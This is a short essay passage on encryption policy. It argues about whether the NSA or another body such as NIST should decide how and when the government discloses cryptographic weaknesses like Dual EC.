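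The case for putting someone other than the NSA in charge rests mostly on argument rather than evidence. An agency that breaks codes may want to keep a weakness secret longer than the public's safety requires, and researchers will suspect this even when it isn't true. Soghoian would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology speak for the government on encryption. But the institute approved Dual EC on the NSA's advice, and it named no vulnerable algorithms in its own statement of December 3. VandeHei describes the NSA as the only federal agency with the technical skill to deal with an encryption crisis, so any other body would have to borrow the NSA's experts or hire its own. If it borrowed them, the NSA could recommend secrecy, and people who gain nothing from reading foreign messages could make the decision. The American Council on Education played a weaker version of this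 role in 1980.
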